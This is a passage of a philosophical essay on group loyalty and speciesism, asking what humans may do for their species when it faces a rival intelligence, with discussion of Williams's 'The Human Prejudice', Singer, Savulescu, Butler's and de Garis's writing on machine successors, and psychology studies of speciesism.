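# Group loyalty, rival intelligences and the ethics of group survival

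## What exactly is in dispute?

The ethics of group loyalty concerns when and how far people may favour members of their own group over outsiders. Most of the literature is about families and nations. A smaller part is about the human species, the widest group most people belong to, and what humans may do for their own kind if they have to share the world with a rival intelligence. A rival intelligence is a non-human being or population that can reason and plan, and whose interests conflict with those of humans. It may be an alien species in a thought experiment or an artificial intelligence.

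Suppose a species from elsewhere settles on Earth. The newcomers are stronger than humans, and wiser by standards humans accept. They keep their promises, settle quarrels without violence, and bear no one malice. But their numbers are growing, they need the same land and water, and both sides can see that if the growth continues, no humans will be left in three hundred years. The newcomers will not limit their growth, because they care about their future children much as humans care about theirs. What are humans morally permitted to do in response?

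Most people have a quick answer, and it tends to bundle together answers to four different questions:

- May humans favour their own kind, just because it is their own?
- May they fight for it, and kill for it?
- Is the survival of a group a moral matter at all, or does moral reasoning stop short of it?
- Could there be a sound argument for letting one's own group come to an end?

Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's schooling while other children go without, but nobody concludes that he may kill another child to get her a kidney she needs. So permission to favour one's own does not imply permission to fight for them. Nor does permission to fight depend on permission to favour. Someone who thinks species is morally irrelevant may still think that humans may resist the newcomers, if she thinks anybody may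 resist being crowded out of existence. And a person who puts survival outside morality cannot claim that humans have a moral right to fight, only that they will.

### Favouring one's own

Partiality means giving someone's interests extra weight because of one's relation to them. Impartiality means giving equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. Hardly anyone is simply one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She treats the candidates alike and her children alike, but she uses merit to choose among candidates and not to decide which child gets dinner. She also gives her children care that she gives no candidate. The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition allows for such cases: a person is impartial in some respect, towards some group, if in that respect it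 makes no difference to her actions which members of the group gain or lose by them. Calling someone impartial is therefore incomplete without saying towards whom. A believer in universal human rights is impartial among humans, but that belief does not settle whether she is also impartial between humans and the newcomers.

Impartiality is not always a virtue either. If a father promises an heirloom to one of his two sons and then tosses a coin to decide who gets it, he is being impartial, but he wrongs the son he made the promise to.

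William Godwin defended the strict view in 1793. He imagined a burning building with time to save only one person, either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writing would improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were his own mother. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, to overturn the verdict? If the newcomers are wiser and do more good per head, Godwin's principle implies that a human should rescue them before other humans. Counting each life equally would eventually favor the newcomers too, if their population keeps growing until it outnumbers humans. But some defenders of equal respect reject counting. John Taurek argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, because only then does the one get the same chance as the rest.

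Partialists think that some favouring is admirable in its own right. A parent who saw her child as merely one among millions would strike most people as monstrous, and partialists deny that this reaction needs an impartial justification. Brad Hooker's position is between the camps, because he judges moral rules from an impartial standpoint but expects the rules that pass to allow a good deal of partiality, such as parents looking after their own children. A similar rule could allow each species to look after its own, and it would give the newcomers the same permission.

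One more piece of vocabulary makes this symmetry easier to see. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, as in "he is my brother" or "I promised". An agent-neutral reason, such as "he is in pain", does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call. Anna has a reason to ring a friend, because the call would make the friend happy. Two general principles could lie behind that reason:

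- For any person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.

If only the first principle applies, Anna has just as much reason to ring a stranger as her friend, provided the call would please both equally. The second principle is agent-relative because its condition mentions *p*. The analysis comes from Thomas Nagel and the term from Derek Parfit. Parfit also applied the term to whole moral theories, calling a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims.

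If we replace "*p*'s friend" with "*p*'s species", humans have a reason to keep humanity going, and the newcomers have a reason of the same form to keep their own kind going. Neither side is mistaken, but neither has given the other a reason to act. A human who wants to convince the newcomers that *they* ought to stop needs an agent-neutral reason, for example that the universe would lose something valuable if humans vanished. But then it matters how much of that value each side has, and the newcomers may have more.

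### Three ways for a group to end

Group survival is the continued existence of a group as that group. It differs from the survival of the people in the group, since either can happen without the other. The newcomers' growth could end humanity in at least three ways.

Rival intelligences might clear land by killing the people who live on it. Or humans, comfortable but a little outclassed, might have fewer and fewer children until there are none, without anyone dying early. A nation or a religion can end in a similar way through assimilation, when its children grow up as members of another group. Or humans might accept an offer to improve them, organ by organ and generation by generation, until their descendants know human history well but have neither a human body nor much of a human temperament.

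Killing wrongs the people who die, because it takes away years they would have had and violates their right not to be attacked. This objection does not apply to the childless ending, in which nobody's life is cut short. One can object instead that human culture stops, and that people now alive may have hoped others would carry on their work. People who dislike the gradual transformation usually object to losing a body or a way of feeling that they love. That objection does not apply to childlessness either, since the last generation stays fully human.

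Consent matters too. If the newcomers secretly put a contraceptive in the water supply, they wrong every living person who wanted a child, even though they kill no one.

International law already distinguishes killing a group's members from destroying the group. The UN General Assembly (1946) described genocide as a denial of "the right of existence of entire human groups", just as homicide denies an individual's right to live. It cited the cultural contributions that humanity loses, and declared the crime "contrary to moral law". The convention in the UN General Assembly's *Prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* (1948) lists five acts, including killing members, imposing measures to prevent births within the group and forcibly transferring its children to another group, so a perpetrator can commit genocide without killing anyone. But each act must be committed with intent to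 destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, and nothing in the convention forbids the members of a people from freely choosing to have no children. The 1946 wording suggests that a group has a right of its own, beyond its members' rights, but whether that is a moral truth or a convenient way of protecting the members is open to argument.

The gradual transformation may not be an ending, depending on what "we" are. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares animalism, on which each of us is a biological organism, with the psychological approach, on which each of us is something like a mind, which might in principle outlast its organism. Suppose the environment decays so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological material. Animalism implies that this is extinction,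 even in a version that Sauchelli broadens to include species descended from *Homo sapiens*. Many psychological accounts imply that everyone survives. If the right mental states can also run on any hardware, some AI systems might count as some of us, and we might not be extinct even if only they remained. Sauchelli doubts this last step, being unconvinced that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness. Even if we would survive the change, we could still have good reason to refuse it.

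### What is right, and what rightness is

Whether humans may fight the newcomers is a question of ethics. Metaethics asks what kind of claim "humans may fight" is, whether it can be true, and why anyone should be guided by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), an entry on the British moral philosopher, describes some of the answers that were current when he began his career. A. J. Ayer held that a person who voices a moral belief expresses an attitude and says nothing true or false. Richard Hare held that she issues a prescription, which is moral only if she is willing to apply it to anyone in a similar position, including herself. On Hare's view, a human who says that an established species may destroy newcomers who threaten to displace it has to accept the same rule when humans are the newcomers on another species' planet.

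A philosopher may correctly analyse how our society uses the word "ought", but Williams asked why that usage should have authority over any other society. The worry is greater with newcomers from another world, who might understand human morality perfectly well and still regard it as a local custom.

The questions about favouring and fighting are mainly ethical. A follower of Ayer and a believer in moral facts disagree about what "wrong" means, but they can still use the same cases to argue about the father and the kidney. The distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons doesn't depend on that disagreement either, because a principle can mention *p*'s species whatever one thinks makes principles binding.

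Whether group survival is a moral matter at all is harder to classify, because "morality doesn't apply when survival is at stake" has two meanings. It can mean that morality then permits anything. This is an ethical claim, which we can test against cases. Or it can mean that moral claims lose their authority at that point, perhaps because they only ever existed to serve the group. Cases alone cannot settle that claim, so assessing it takes metaethics. An argument for letting one's group end needs ethical premises to show that the ending would be acceptable, or even required, and a metaethical account of why that conclusion should move people whose deepest attachments oppose it.

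### Butler's machines and de Garis's war

On 13 June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius", that helped inspire his novel *Erewhon*. *Darwin among the Machines* applied the idea of evolution to machinery. Butler wrote that all machines descend from the lever, that the watch descends from the clocks of the thirteenth century, and that by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler predicted that these successors would be stronger and morally better than humans, with no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience. They would not kill anybody, since they would need people to repair them and build their young. They would keep humans as we keep horses and dogs, and man would be "probably better off in his state of domestication" than he is now.

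Butler concludes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against" the machines, and that every one of them "should be destroyed by the well-wisher of his species". He adds that any objection that this is impossible only proves that the servitude has already begun.

Butler's prediction gives little reason for the war he calls for. He predicts that individual humans will survive, and that the species will survive and even improve. Humans lose only their supremacy. The letter is at least partly a joke (he also claims in it that meat-eating has, on balance, made farm animals happier), and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the call to war. But a reader who agrees with it has slipped from wishing humanity well to wanting it in charge.

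Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan and later in China, named the sides in this dispute. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) imagines "artilects", or artificial intellects, that redesign themselves beyond human understanding. Humanity splits between "Cosmists", who want to let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras", who want to stop them. In *The Artilect War*, a 2005 book he later condensed into a paper, de Garis renamed the Terras "Terrans", added a third camp of "Cyborgs" who want to become artilects themselves, and predicted a war late in this century that kills billions.

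The war de Garis predicts is between humans. The Terrans strike before any artilect exists, because afterwards they would lose, and they justify killing a few million Cosmists by the billions of people they expect to save. That argument counts human lives and hardly relies on loyalty to the species, so a strict impartialist could accept its form. But it fits badly with the rest of his forecast, in which the Cosmists see the strike coming and the fighting kills billions. If billions die, the Terrans can no longer appeal to lives saved in any simple way. They would have to say that the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of most of its members, which is a claim about group survival. De Garis extrapolates the death toll from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, so it deserves little weight. Another Terran motive, horror at seeing one's children become artilects, is about transformation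 and does not depend on anyone being killed.

On the Cosmist side, three of the six arguments de Garis lists are predictions. Human curiosity, economic momentum and military rivalry may explain why people will build artilects, but they do not show that people should. His 1990 paper raises a more properly moral point when he asks whether humanity might have a "moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution", so that holding back would be a crime on a cosmic scale. But earlier in the same paper he writes that what humans consider moral is "merely the result of our biological evolution". If that is all morality is, it is unclear what would give a cosmic duty its authority.

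De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He reports that the answers split between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend such a lecture are not a representative sample of the public, but the disagreement is real. Larry Page and Elon Musk, who have both funded AI development, have since reportedly quarrelled over it. De Garis also complained that philosophers were largely unaware of the issue, but Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", which considers a case of superior aliens arriving on Earth, was already in print by then.

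## Is being human a moral reason, or only a prejudice?

Williams wrote *The Human Prejudice*, one of his last essays, to defend something most people do without thinking. When they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they want help to go in at once and don't first ask what those people are like. Critics call this habit speciesism. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* is the usual starting point for the debate, described it as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species, on a par with racism and sexism. His position has hardly changed over the decades, according to *The Speciesism Debate*, a survey of the controversy. Williams preferred to call the habit humanism, the view that being human is itself a reason for special concern among humans.

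### Important to whom?

Humanism can easily be understood as the claim that humans are the most important things in the universe. Williams traces this idea through the Renaissance, when writers who followed Petrarch celebrated human beings as the most perfect of creatures. Luther thought humans were wretched and fallen, but he also thought their fall mattered absolutely, because it was a central concern of God's. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell expresses a gloomy modern version, which still ranks humans on a cosmic scale but puts them very near the bottom.

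Williams thinks the gloomy version treats humans as failing a test that doesn't exist. If the universe has no point of view, human life can be neither trivial nor glorious from that point of view. Only creatures have points of view, and from the human one, humans matter a good deal. So a person who favours humans doesn't have to believe that they are more important absolutely, and may only mean that they are "more important to us". This reason is agent-relative, so the newcomers who are crowding humans off the Earth could give the same reason for favouring themselves.

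Williams also suspected the critics of the mistake they saw in humanists. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, a notice for his lecture of the same title, quotes him as saying that their view involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". That may be true of some critics, but not all. Teaching notes from the College of Charleston, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, contain the reply that someone who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as her own is also judging from a human point of view. She can disagree with Williams without attributing any attitudes to the universe.

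The reply is sound, and Williams could accept most of it. He says himself that concern for animals is a human disposition, and he cites the dictionary definition of "humane" as support. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) is the fullest defence of the essay against Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Grau reads Williams as having no real argument with a person who values sentience but not humanity as such. Williams only denies that her values have a firmer foundation than his. But then the lack of a cosmic viewpoint favours neither side. It clears humanists of a silly belief about the universe but doesn't show that they are right to favour humans.

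### A reason with nothing behind it

Critics also complain that humanists give no reason for their preference. If an employer turns somebody down "because he's black", we ask what that has to do with the job. The critics think "because it's human" needs the same kind of justification.

Williams answers that few racists or sexists have thought race or sex was a reason by itself. For as long as they could, they discriminated without explaining why. When someone demanded an explanation, they made false claims that black people or women had weaker intellects or characters, which served to keep the system of discrimination going. Humanists, by contrast, profess their preference openly, as the familiar idea of human rights shows, and don't usually cite further facts to support it.

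Williams doubts that human abilities could justify preferring humans, even though we have language, literature and technology to a degree that no other animal on Earth approaches. Must a farmer who sprays his crops with insecticide believe that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects? Insects are an evolutionary marvel too, and ranking literature above beetles seems to appeal to cosmic importance again. If the farmer says instead that *we* care more about literature, he is expressing the human preference and has not yet justified it.

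Savulescu objects that racists could argue the same way. A racist could drop the pseudo-science and treat race as a basic reason, and a humanist could adopt bad rationalisations, such as the claim that only humans have souls. On this view, the difference Williams noticed between racism and humanism is an accident of history. Grau replies that Williams was only describing how these attitudes work in practice, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. He adds that Williams explicitly denies that the difference proves humanism is free of prejudice.

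Grau is right about what Williams wrote, but a racist who stops at "because he's white" and offers no further reason is still a racist. So stopping at "because she's human" cannot by itself make the humanists' attitude respectable.

Williams has a better argument for distinguishing humanism from racism. Other animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is prejudiced whatever his answer, because black people have their own views, including views on how to treat him. Grau fairly complains that Savulescu passes over this argument. The difference is real, and it is humanists' best reason for saying that they are not like racists, but it disappears when humans face a rival intelligence that can argue back. Williams says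 that a human who thought the only question about intelligent visitors was how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

### Do minds matter more than membership?

Personism is the view that capacities such as self-awareness and rationality matter morally, and species does not. Singer and his co-author Helga Kuhse hold that these capacities make someone a person, and that they are why killing a human is usually more serious than killing an animal. Singer also cites Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings who can see themselves as existing over time.

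Personists apply the test to each individual separately and count only the capacities the individual has now. An embryo fails, although it may develop those capacities later. So does a patient in the last stages of dementia, whom Tooley calls an "ex-person". Singer openly accepts such conclusions, including some about infanticide that most people find appalling.

Williams asks why capacities such as rationality and self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human isn't. One answer is that we value them and hate to see anyone lose them. But we also value human beings, so this doesn't explain why only the capacities should count. Another answer is that the world is better for containing rational, self-aware beings. Williams thinks this returns to the idea of absolute importance and adds the flattering claim that the qualities most of us happen to have are "being cheered on by the universe".

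His two options leave out that a scalded pig's pain is bad *for the pig*, whether or not humans or the universe mind it. The Charleston notes treat the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics, and Savulescu similarly says that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it. This view doesn't look especially enchanted. The notes add that a reason like "it has a complex culture" applies to animals too, so a person who offers it has said more than "it's one of ours". This seems right, and it gives personists an advantage when they have to explain themselves to newcomers. The newcomers could see the point of a rule against causing pain, since pain is bad for them too, but they might see no point in a rule that favours humans.

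Williams's challenge works better against the personist's appeal to rationality than against an appeal to pain. It is easy to say why pain is bad for the creature that feels it, but much harder to say why a creature that reasons well should have a stronger claim to live than one that reasons badly, unless one already admires reasoning.

Singer's own view is based on utilitarianism. On Williams's rough summary, Singer thinks that only the amount of suffering ultimately matters, and that persons deserve special attention because they can suffer in special ways. Utilitarians sometimes explain this view with an ideal observer, an imaginary figure who knows about all suffering and minds all of it equally. Human sympathy is weaker toward people who are far away or unrelated to us, and toward other species. The ideal observer represents sympathy without these limits.

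Williams takes the model literally. He asks the reader to imagine feeling, for even a few seconds, every pain that any creature is now in. It would be an unendurable nightmare, he says, and anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. A good part of the nightmare would consist of animals hurting other animals, and Williams finds something crazy in the idea that we should set about policing nature. (Jeff McMahan, another critic of speciesism, has since said that he is inclined to think we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.)

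Singer and Savulescu both answered that this objection applies only to people who want to minimise suffering and don't care about happiness. In their view, an observer who also took in the world's pleasures would want to destroy it only if he were an extreme pessimist. Grau thinks the objection still holds. He compares the observer's situation to the question Ivan asks his brother Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whether he would create a world of happy people if it required the torture of one small child. Alyosha says he would not. Grau suggests that any observer who resembled a decent human being would be in too much torment for the pleasures to console him.

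Singer has the stronger argument here. Declining to create a world differs from blowing up one full of people who want to go on living, as Grau admits. A utilitarian can also treat the observer as a bookkeeper who adds up harms and benefits, rather than as someone with feelings. But this weakens her case, since the observer's original appeal was that his outlook seemed like our own compassion without the bias. If no actual compassion could be like that, she needs another argument for acting on the bookkeeper's total.

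### Reasons that start from what people care about

People disagree about this partly because they disagree about what reasons are. Williams held that all reasons for action are internal, meaning that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could lead her to decide to do it. Suppose a father has no wish to learn first aid, but he loves his small daughter and would want to learn if he thought about how easily toddlers choke. On this view, he already has a reason to learn. Williams would say he had no such reason if clear thinking could not lead him from anything he cares about to wanting to learn.

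Believers in external reasons disagree, since they think a person can have a reason whatever her motivations are. Singer told Walker, in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, that Kant, Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit were objectivists about reasons, opposed to a tradition that runs from Hume to Ayer.

Williams counted many things as motivation, and a list Grau quotes includes habits of evaluation, emotional reactions, projects and personal loyalties. So loyalty to humanity can be one starting point for a person's deliberation. She doesn't have to derive it from something more respectable first, although she may end up revising it.

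Savulescu objected that, on this view, parents who happened not to care about their children would have no reason to care about them, and "anything goes". Grau makes two replies. The first is that parents who don't care now may still be able to come to care through sound reasoning, so Savulescu has described a cruder theory than the one Williams held. The second is that external reasons would not settle the dispute even if they existed, because one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

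The second reply is convincing, so a reader can compare humanism with personism without settling the theory of reasons. The first is weaker than it looks, because for some people there may be no route from what they care about to any special loyalty to their species. De Garis's Cosmists, who want to build artilects even at the risk of humanity's end, may include such people, however clearly they think. On Williams's theory, these people have no reason to be loyal and aren't making a mistake. When he says that humans are more important "to us", he speaks only for those of us who care, or who would care if they thought it through.

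### The visitors

Near the end of his essay, Williams imagines intelligent creatures arriving from elsewhere. He considers some versions of this story easy. If the visitors want to eat us, it would be crazy to debate whether they have a right to, and he quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner on a tiger that attacks him: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." The case is also easy if they have come to help in ways we can recognise as help.

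Williams then imagines a harder case, in which the visitors are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms. They want to live with us, "rather closely", and to make the world more disgusting by our standards. Williams doubts it would help much if a moral philosopher reminded us that benevolence is morally significant and ugliness isn't.

In the version that matters most for Williams's argument, the visitors are moderately good-looking, very reasonable and extremely kind. They have far more experience than humans of running peaceful societies, and they have learned that too much species self-assertion, or even cultural autonomy, makes a society unstable. So, without killing or hurting anyone, they will rid us of our prejudices and of as many of our cultural and other peculiarities as necessary. Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism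 would want us to join the visitors on principle, rather than give in because we couldn't beat them.

Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would rally to a slogan like "Defend humanity", and he compares them to a people, such as the Basques, defending its culture against a larger group that wants to absorb it. The ethical concept in both cases is loyalty to one's group, or identity with it. "Human being" is not itself an ethical concept, and neither is "Basque", even for a Basque separatist. Williams's main lesson is that we already apply this concept of loyalty or identity to our species whenever we give a human special consideration for being human. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to *its* species in reply.

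Williams has reservations about this kind of loyalty. He notices that critically minded people tend to approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate groups and to dislike it in dominant ones, and he leaves open why. He respects the energy it can give and the sense of a life with a particular character, but says we may rightly be sceptical of "the coercive rhetoric, the lies about differences, and the sheer violence" that often come with it. He grants that some of these worries also apply to species loyalty, and that opponents of speciesism therefore often have a point about particular policies towards animals.

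These reservations weaken the analogy more than he admits. Humans would be subordinate to the managerial visitors, but at present they are the dominant group. Someone with the common attitude he describes could support the resisters and still condemn the way humans treat pigs. The fantasy shows that species loyalty is an intelligible ethical idea, and perhaps an attractive one in a weak group. It shows little about whether a strong group should act on that loyalty, as humans do when they show the preference Singer attacks.

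The collaborators would presumably rely on principles that humans share with the visitors, the kind that some philosophers think any rational agent could accept. Williams notes that such principles need not favour the collaborators. Perhaps the two species are too different to live together, and the best they can do is sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. But he allows that the collaborators win the argument if the two species must live together and the visitors are right that human prejudices cause instability and injustice.

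Williams then supposes that these fair-minded and far-sighted visitors conclude that humans cannot be reformed, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He argues that a collaborator who hesitated could never be sure that her hesitation wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. The only question left at that point, he says, is "Which side are you on?" He doesn't claim that wise visitors would judge humans this way, or that a collaborator would have to agree with them.

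This question is disturbing only if the alien visitors are better than we are. Readers sometimes apply it to the wrong case. *Gorgons Visit Earth*, a Speaking of Research blog post on animal experiments, applies it to a malevolent species that attacks the Earth, which is one of Williams's easy cases.

Singer answered that we should say "I'm on the side that does what is right" rather than "my tribe, right or wrong". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. If it were the only way, he argues, we should reject the species instinct and accept the verdict. Savulescu is less direct. He defends a human's resistance by appealing to self-interest, which Grau considers a change of subject, but he also writes that on his view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". He allows that we might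 have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line.

Grau admires Singer's candour and doubts that argument can take the two sides much further. Singer accepts as a hard truth the consequence that Williams presents as absurd. Singer's answer is at least consistent, and people who put their own side first, right or wrong, have done terrible things. But it depends on humans being able to find out what is right without relying on anything peculiar to human life, and Williams denies that they can.

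There are more positions between the two than either allows. A person can reject speciesism without being a utilitarian. She may hold that nobody may kill a person of any species for the sake of a better world. She can put that principle to the visitors in good conscience, and if they come to kill her, she can resist without relying on loyalty to her species. If the principle also protected people's control over their own minds, it would cover many of the people the managerial visitors propose to alter without asking.

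Her principle gives no grounds for objecting if the visitors ask and people agree. If each generation freely gave up a little more of what was distinctive about human life, nobody's rights would be violated. Anyone who still thought this a loss worth opposing would have to appeal to an attachment to human ways as such. Williams's concept of species loyalty is needed more here than in the dramatic case with which he ends, because nothing else could support the objection.

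### What "human" means

Savulescu's most persistent objection is that species is arbitrary. Being human, he writes, is merely a matter of interbreeding or chromosomes, and nothing moral follows from that. He imagines us discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, which seems to show that species never mattered to us.

Grau thinks the case of the silicon neighbours proves that chemistry never mattered to us. He holds that the concept that matters morally is the everyday concept of a human being. People had this concept long before they knew anything about genes, and it already includes ideas about how to treat those it applies to. In this sense, the silicon neighbours would be human. Grau takes the point from the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita. Gaita describes the everyday concept as formed by our responses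 to each other and little affected by the scientific criterion. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau thinks Patrone, too, denies that Williams's concept of the human is simply biological.

Diamond's best-known example is that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no self-awareness or rationality, and it cannot suffer. If only these capacities mattered to us, there would be nothing wrong with eating people who had died in accidents, as long as no relatives objected, but almost everybody thinks it would be wrong. Elizabeth Anderson gives the example that a child has a right to learn language, while even a chimpanzee clever enough to learn some does not.

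Savulescu notes that doctors withdraw feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state, and he takes this to show that we don't value a human life once the capacities are gone. The Charleston notes suggest that we also wouldn't use every available resource to rescue someone in that condition from a burning building. Grau answers that it's far from obvious that removing a tube expresses no value for a life. McMahan is more forthright than Savulescu about practices that conflict with their view. He grants that someone who looks only at individual capacities will find it hard to justify our funeral customs, and asks whether this should make us doubt the theory or the customs.

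The everyday concept is a good answer to the charge that humanism rests on chromosomes, but it fits Williams's text less neatly than Grau suggests. Williams insists that a human embryo isn't yet a human being, so he probably doesn't have a genetic test in mind. Yet he also says that a human being is "an animal belonging to a particular species, our species", and the loyalty his resisters feel is to the species.

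Grau's defence of humanism faces a further difficulty, which matters more for rivals. If the silicon neighbours count as human because we have lived among them, worked with them and buried them, then the boundary depends on a shared life and could move. After a few generations of living alongside the newcomers, people might come to see them as part of "us". Relying on a shared life makes humanism less arbitrary, but it also makes it less clear whom the humanist has to defend.

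### Strangers and chimpanzees

Savulescu said that, despite appearances, people really value the characteristics that make someone a person. Psychologists have tested this claim. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people put humans before animals because of differences in mental capacity, or because they favour their own species. Species and mental capacity go together in ordinary life, so the researchers had to separate them. They ran six studies with 2,217 participants.

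The design tests what *Humans first* calls the mental capacity principle, that people value humans more because humans can plan, speak, judge and feel complex emotions. If people follow this principle, someone choosing between a human stranger and a chimpanzee of equal capacity should have no preference, and should choose the chimpanzee if it is more capable. However, in a summary of this and related work, *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that most adults say they would save the human's life, or relieve the human's suffering, even when the human is only as intelligent as the chimpanzee, or less intelligent.

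*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, a review of the group's studies, reports the same preference even for humans who cannot suffer and arguably no longer have any interests. This finding is hard to reconcile with Savulescu's reading of the feeding tubes.

The questions in this research may themselves push people towards choosing the human, but they do allow a personist's answers, which most human participants didn't give. Jotautaitė and colleagues got such answers when they put psychological measures from the research to seven large language models, asking each item 50 times. At equal capacity the models showed no preference between species, and when the animal was more capable they tended to choose it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their training data probably included the surveys, so their answers are weak evidence of what machines value.

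Capacity still had some influence on people. Participants gave it more weight when judging animals than when judging humans, which the researchers say could itself count as speciesist. Caviola and colleagues also found that many participants thought every individual, human or not, should put its own species first, which is very close to Williams's "more important to us". Some participants also tended to see humans as superior in an absolute sense. Williams was right that one can favour humans without believing in their absolute importance, but some people do seem to believe in it.

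So Savulescu's claim, at least in its simple form, is false of most participants. He could argue instead that they may have been responding to capacities that humans *typically* have, and gave an impaired human credit for belonging to a kind whose members can usually reason and plan. Shelly Kagan, who has explored a version of personism without fully endorsing it, argues that either personism is itself speciesist or most people are not speciesists. The experiments make the second possibility harder to believe, unless people do extend credit in this way. But a personist who allows such credit no longer judges each individual by the capacities they have now, which is what distinguished personism from humanism.

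The fact that most people favour humans cannot show that the preference is justified. Singer has accused most people of speciesism since the 1970s. A survey of slave owners would have found a strong preference for white people, but no one would cite it to defend them.

On Williams's theory of reasons, the survey results have some bearing on what people have reason to do, because deliberation has to start from motivations they already have, and these evidently include loyalty to humans. But the results don't show whether that loyalty would survive sound deliberation, in which a person might learn more about chimpanzees or listen to the newcomers. Children are also less inclined than adults to put humans ahead of animals, a difference that Caviola, Wilks and colleagues set out to explain in *Becoming speciesist*, with experiments in the United States and Spain. Adults may have picked up part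 of their loyalty to the species while growing up, much as they pick up loyalty to a country. That doesn't discredit it, since people also have to learn to keep promises. But Williams wondered whether the human prejudice might be inescapable for us, and if children have less of it, a different upbringing might leave adults with less of it too.

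## What would separate loyalty to a species from racism?

People can learn loyalty to their race in childhood, feel it deeply and share it with most of their neighbours, just as they can with loyalty to their species. Critics of humanism therefore object that a racist can use any argument a humanist gives for species loyalty to defend racial loyalty. Humanists cannot answer this objection with Williams's claim that species loyalty needs no further ground.

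Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, use a drowning case to present the problem. Two people are drowning to the left of a pier and one to the right, and you have time to reach only one side. Ordinarily you should save the two. If the one on the right is your brother, though, it seems permissible to save him and let the two strangers drown. But if he is unrelated to you and belongs to your race while the other two don't, his race gives you no justification for saving him instead of them.

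Now suppose the one on the right is a human stranger and the two on the left belong to the newcomers' species. Is the human more like your brother or the stranger of your own race? Hurka (1997) asks the same question about compatriots in *The justification of national partiality*.

Letting every species favour its own doesn't show that humanists are fair. McMahan observes in *The Limits of National Partiality* that a principle that everyone should be loyal to their own nation isn't biased towards any nation. The same is true of a principle that everyone should be loyal to their own race, yet it would still let you leave the two strangers to drown.

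### Being alike

Racists usually claim that people of their race are alike in some way that matters. McMahan replies that the traits members of a race may really share, such as skin colour or a type of hair, have no moral significance. Intelligence and good character do have some, but no race has a set of virtues that all its members possess and nobody else does. He thinks racists deceive themselves because their belief flatters them, rather than making an innocent mistake about the facts.

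Humanists who appeal to human reason or language run into the same dilemma. If species is only a matter of chromosomes, it is as superficial as skin colour. Reasoning seems more important, but some humans cannot do it and the newcomers do it better. Even a virtue that all humans and only humans had would be a strange basis for loyalty. McMahan points out that if a nation's qualities are admirable, foreigners have as much reason as compatriots to favour the people who have them. By the same argument, humans who admire wisdom and gentleness should favour the newcomers.

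Feeling drawn to our own kind doesn't prove much either. McMahan describes experiments in which psychologists told people they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots on a screen. That was enough to make them favour other overestimators, even if they weren't really in the group.

He makes an exception for races that suffer discrimination. Most of us approve of solidarity among their members, and he argues that it need not depend on race, because they are also united by unjust treatment. He compares them to deaf Americans, many of whom feel a strong loyalty to other deaf people. He thinks deafness in itself is no more significant than left-handedness, but exclusion from much of society is. Bascara, who works on global justice at the University of London, similarly concludes that people may give special weight to their own nation's economic wellbeing only if that nation is oppressed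 and developing.

Humans could claim this exception if the newcomers oppressed them, and their solidarity would not be racist. But their loyalty would be to fellow victims, so a chimpanzee or a dissident newcomer who suffered under the same regime would have the same claim on it. Humans cannot claim the exception now, because they dominate every other species on Earth.

### Projects, relationships and individuals

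In *Partiality*, Simon Keller compares three accounts of why you have a reason to save your brother. On the projects view, the reason comes from his place in your life and your commitments.

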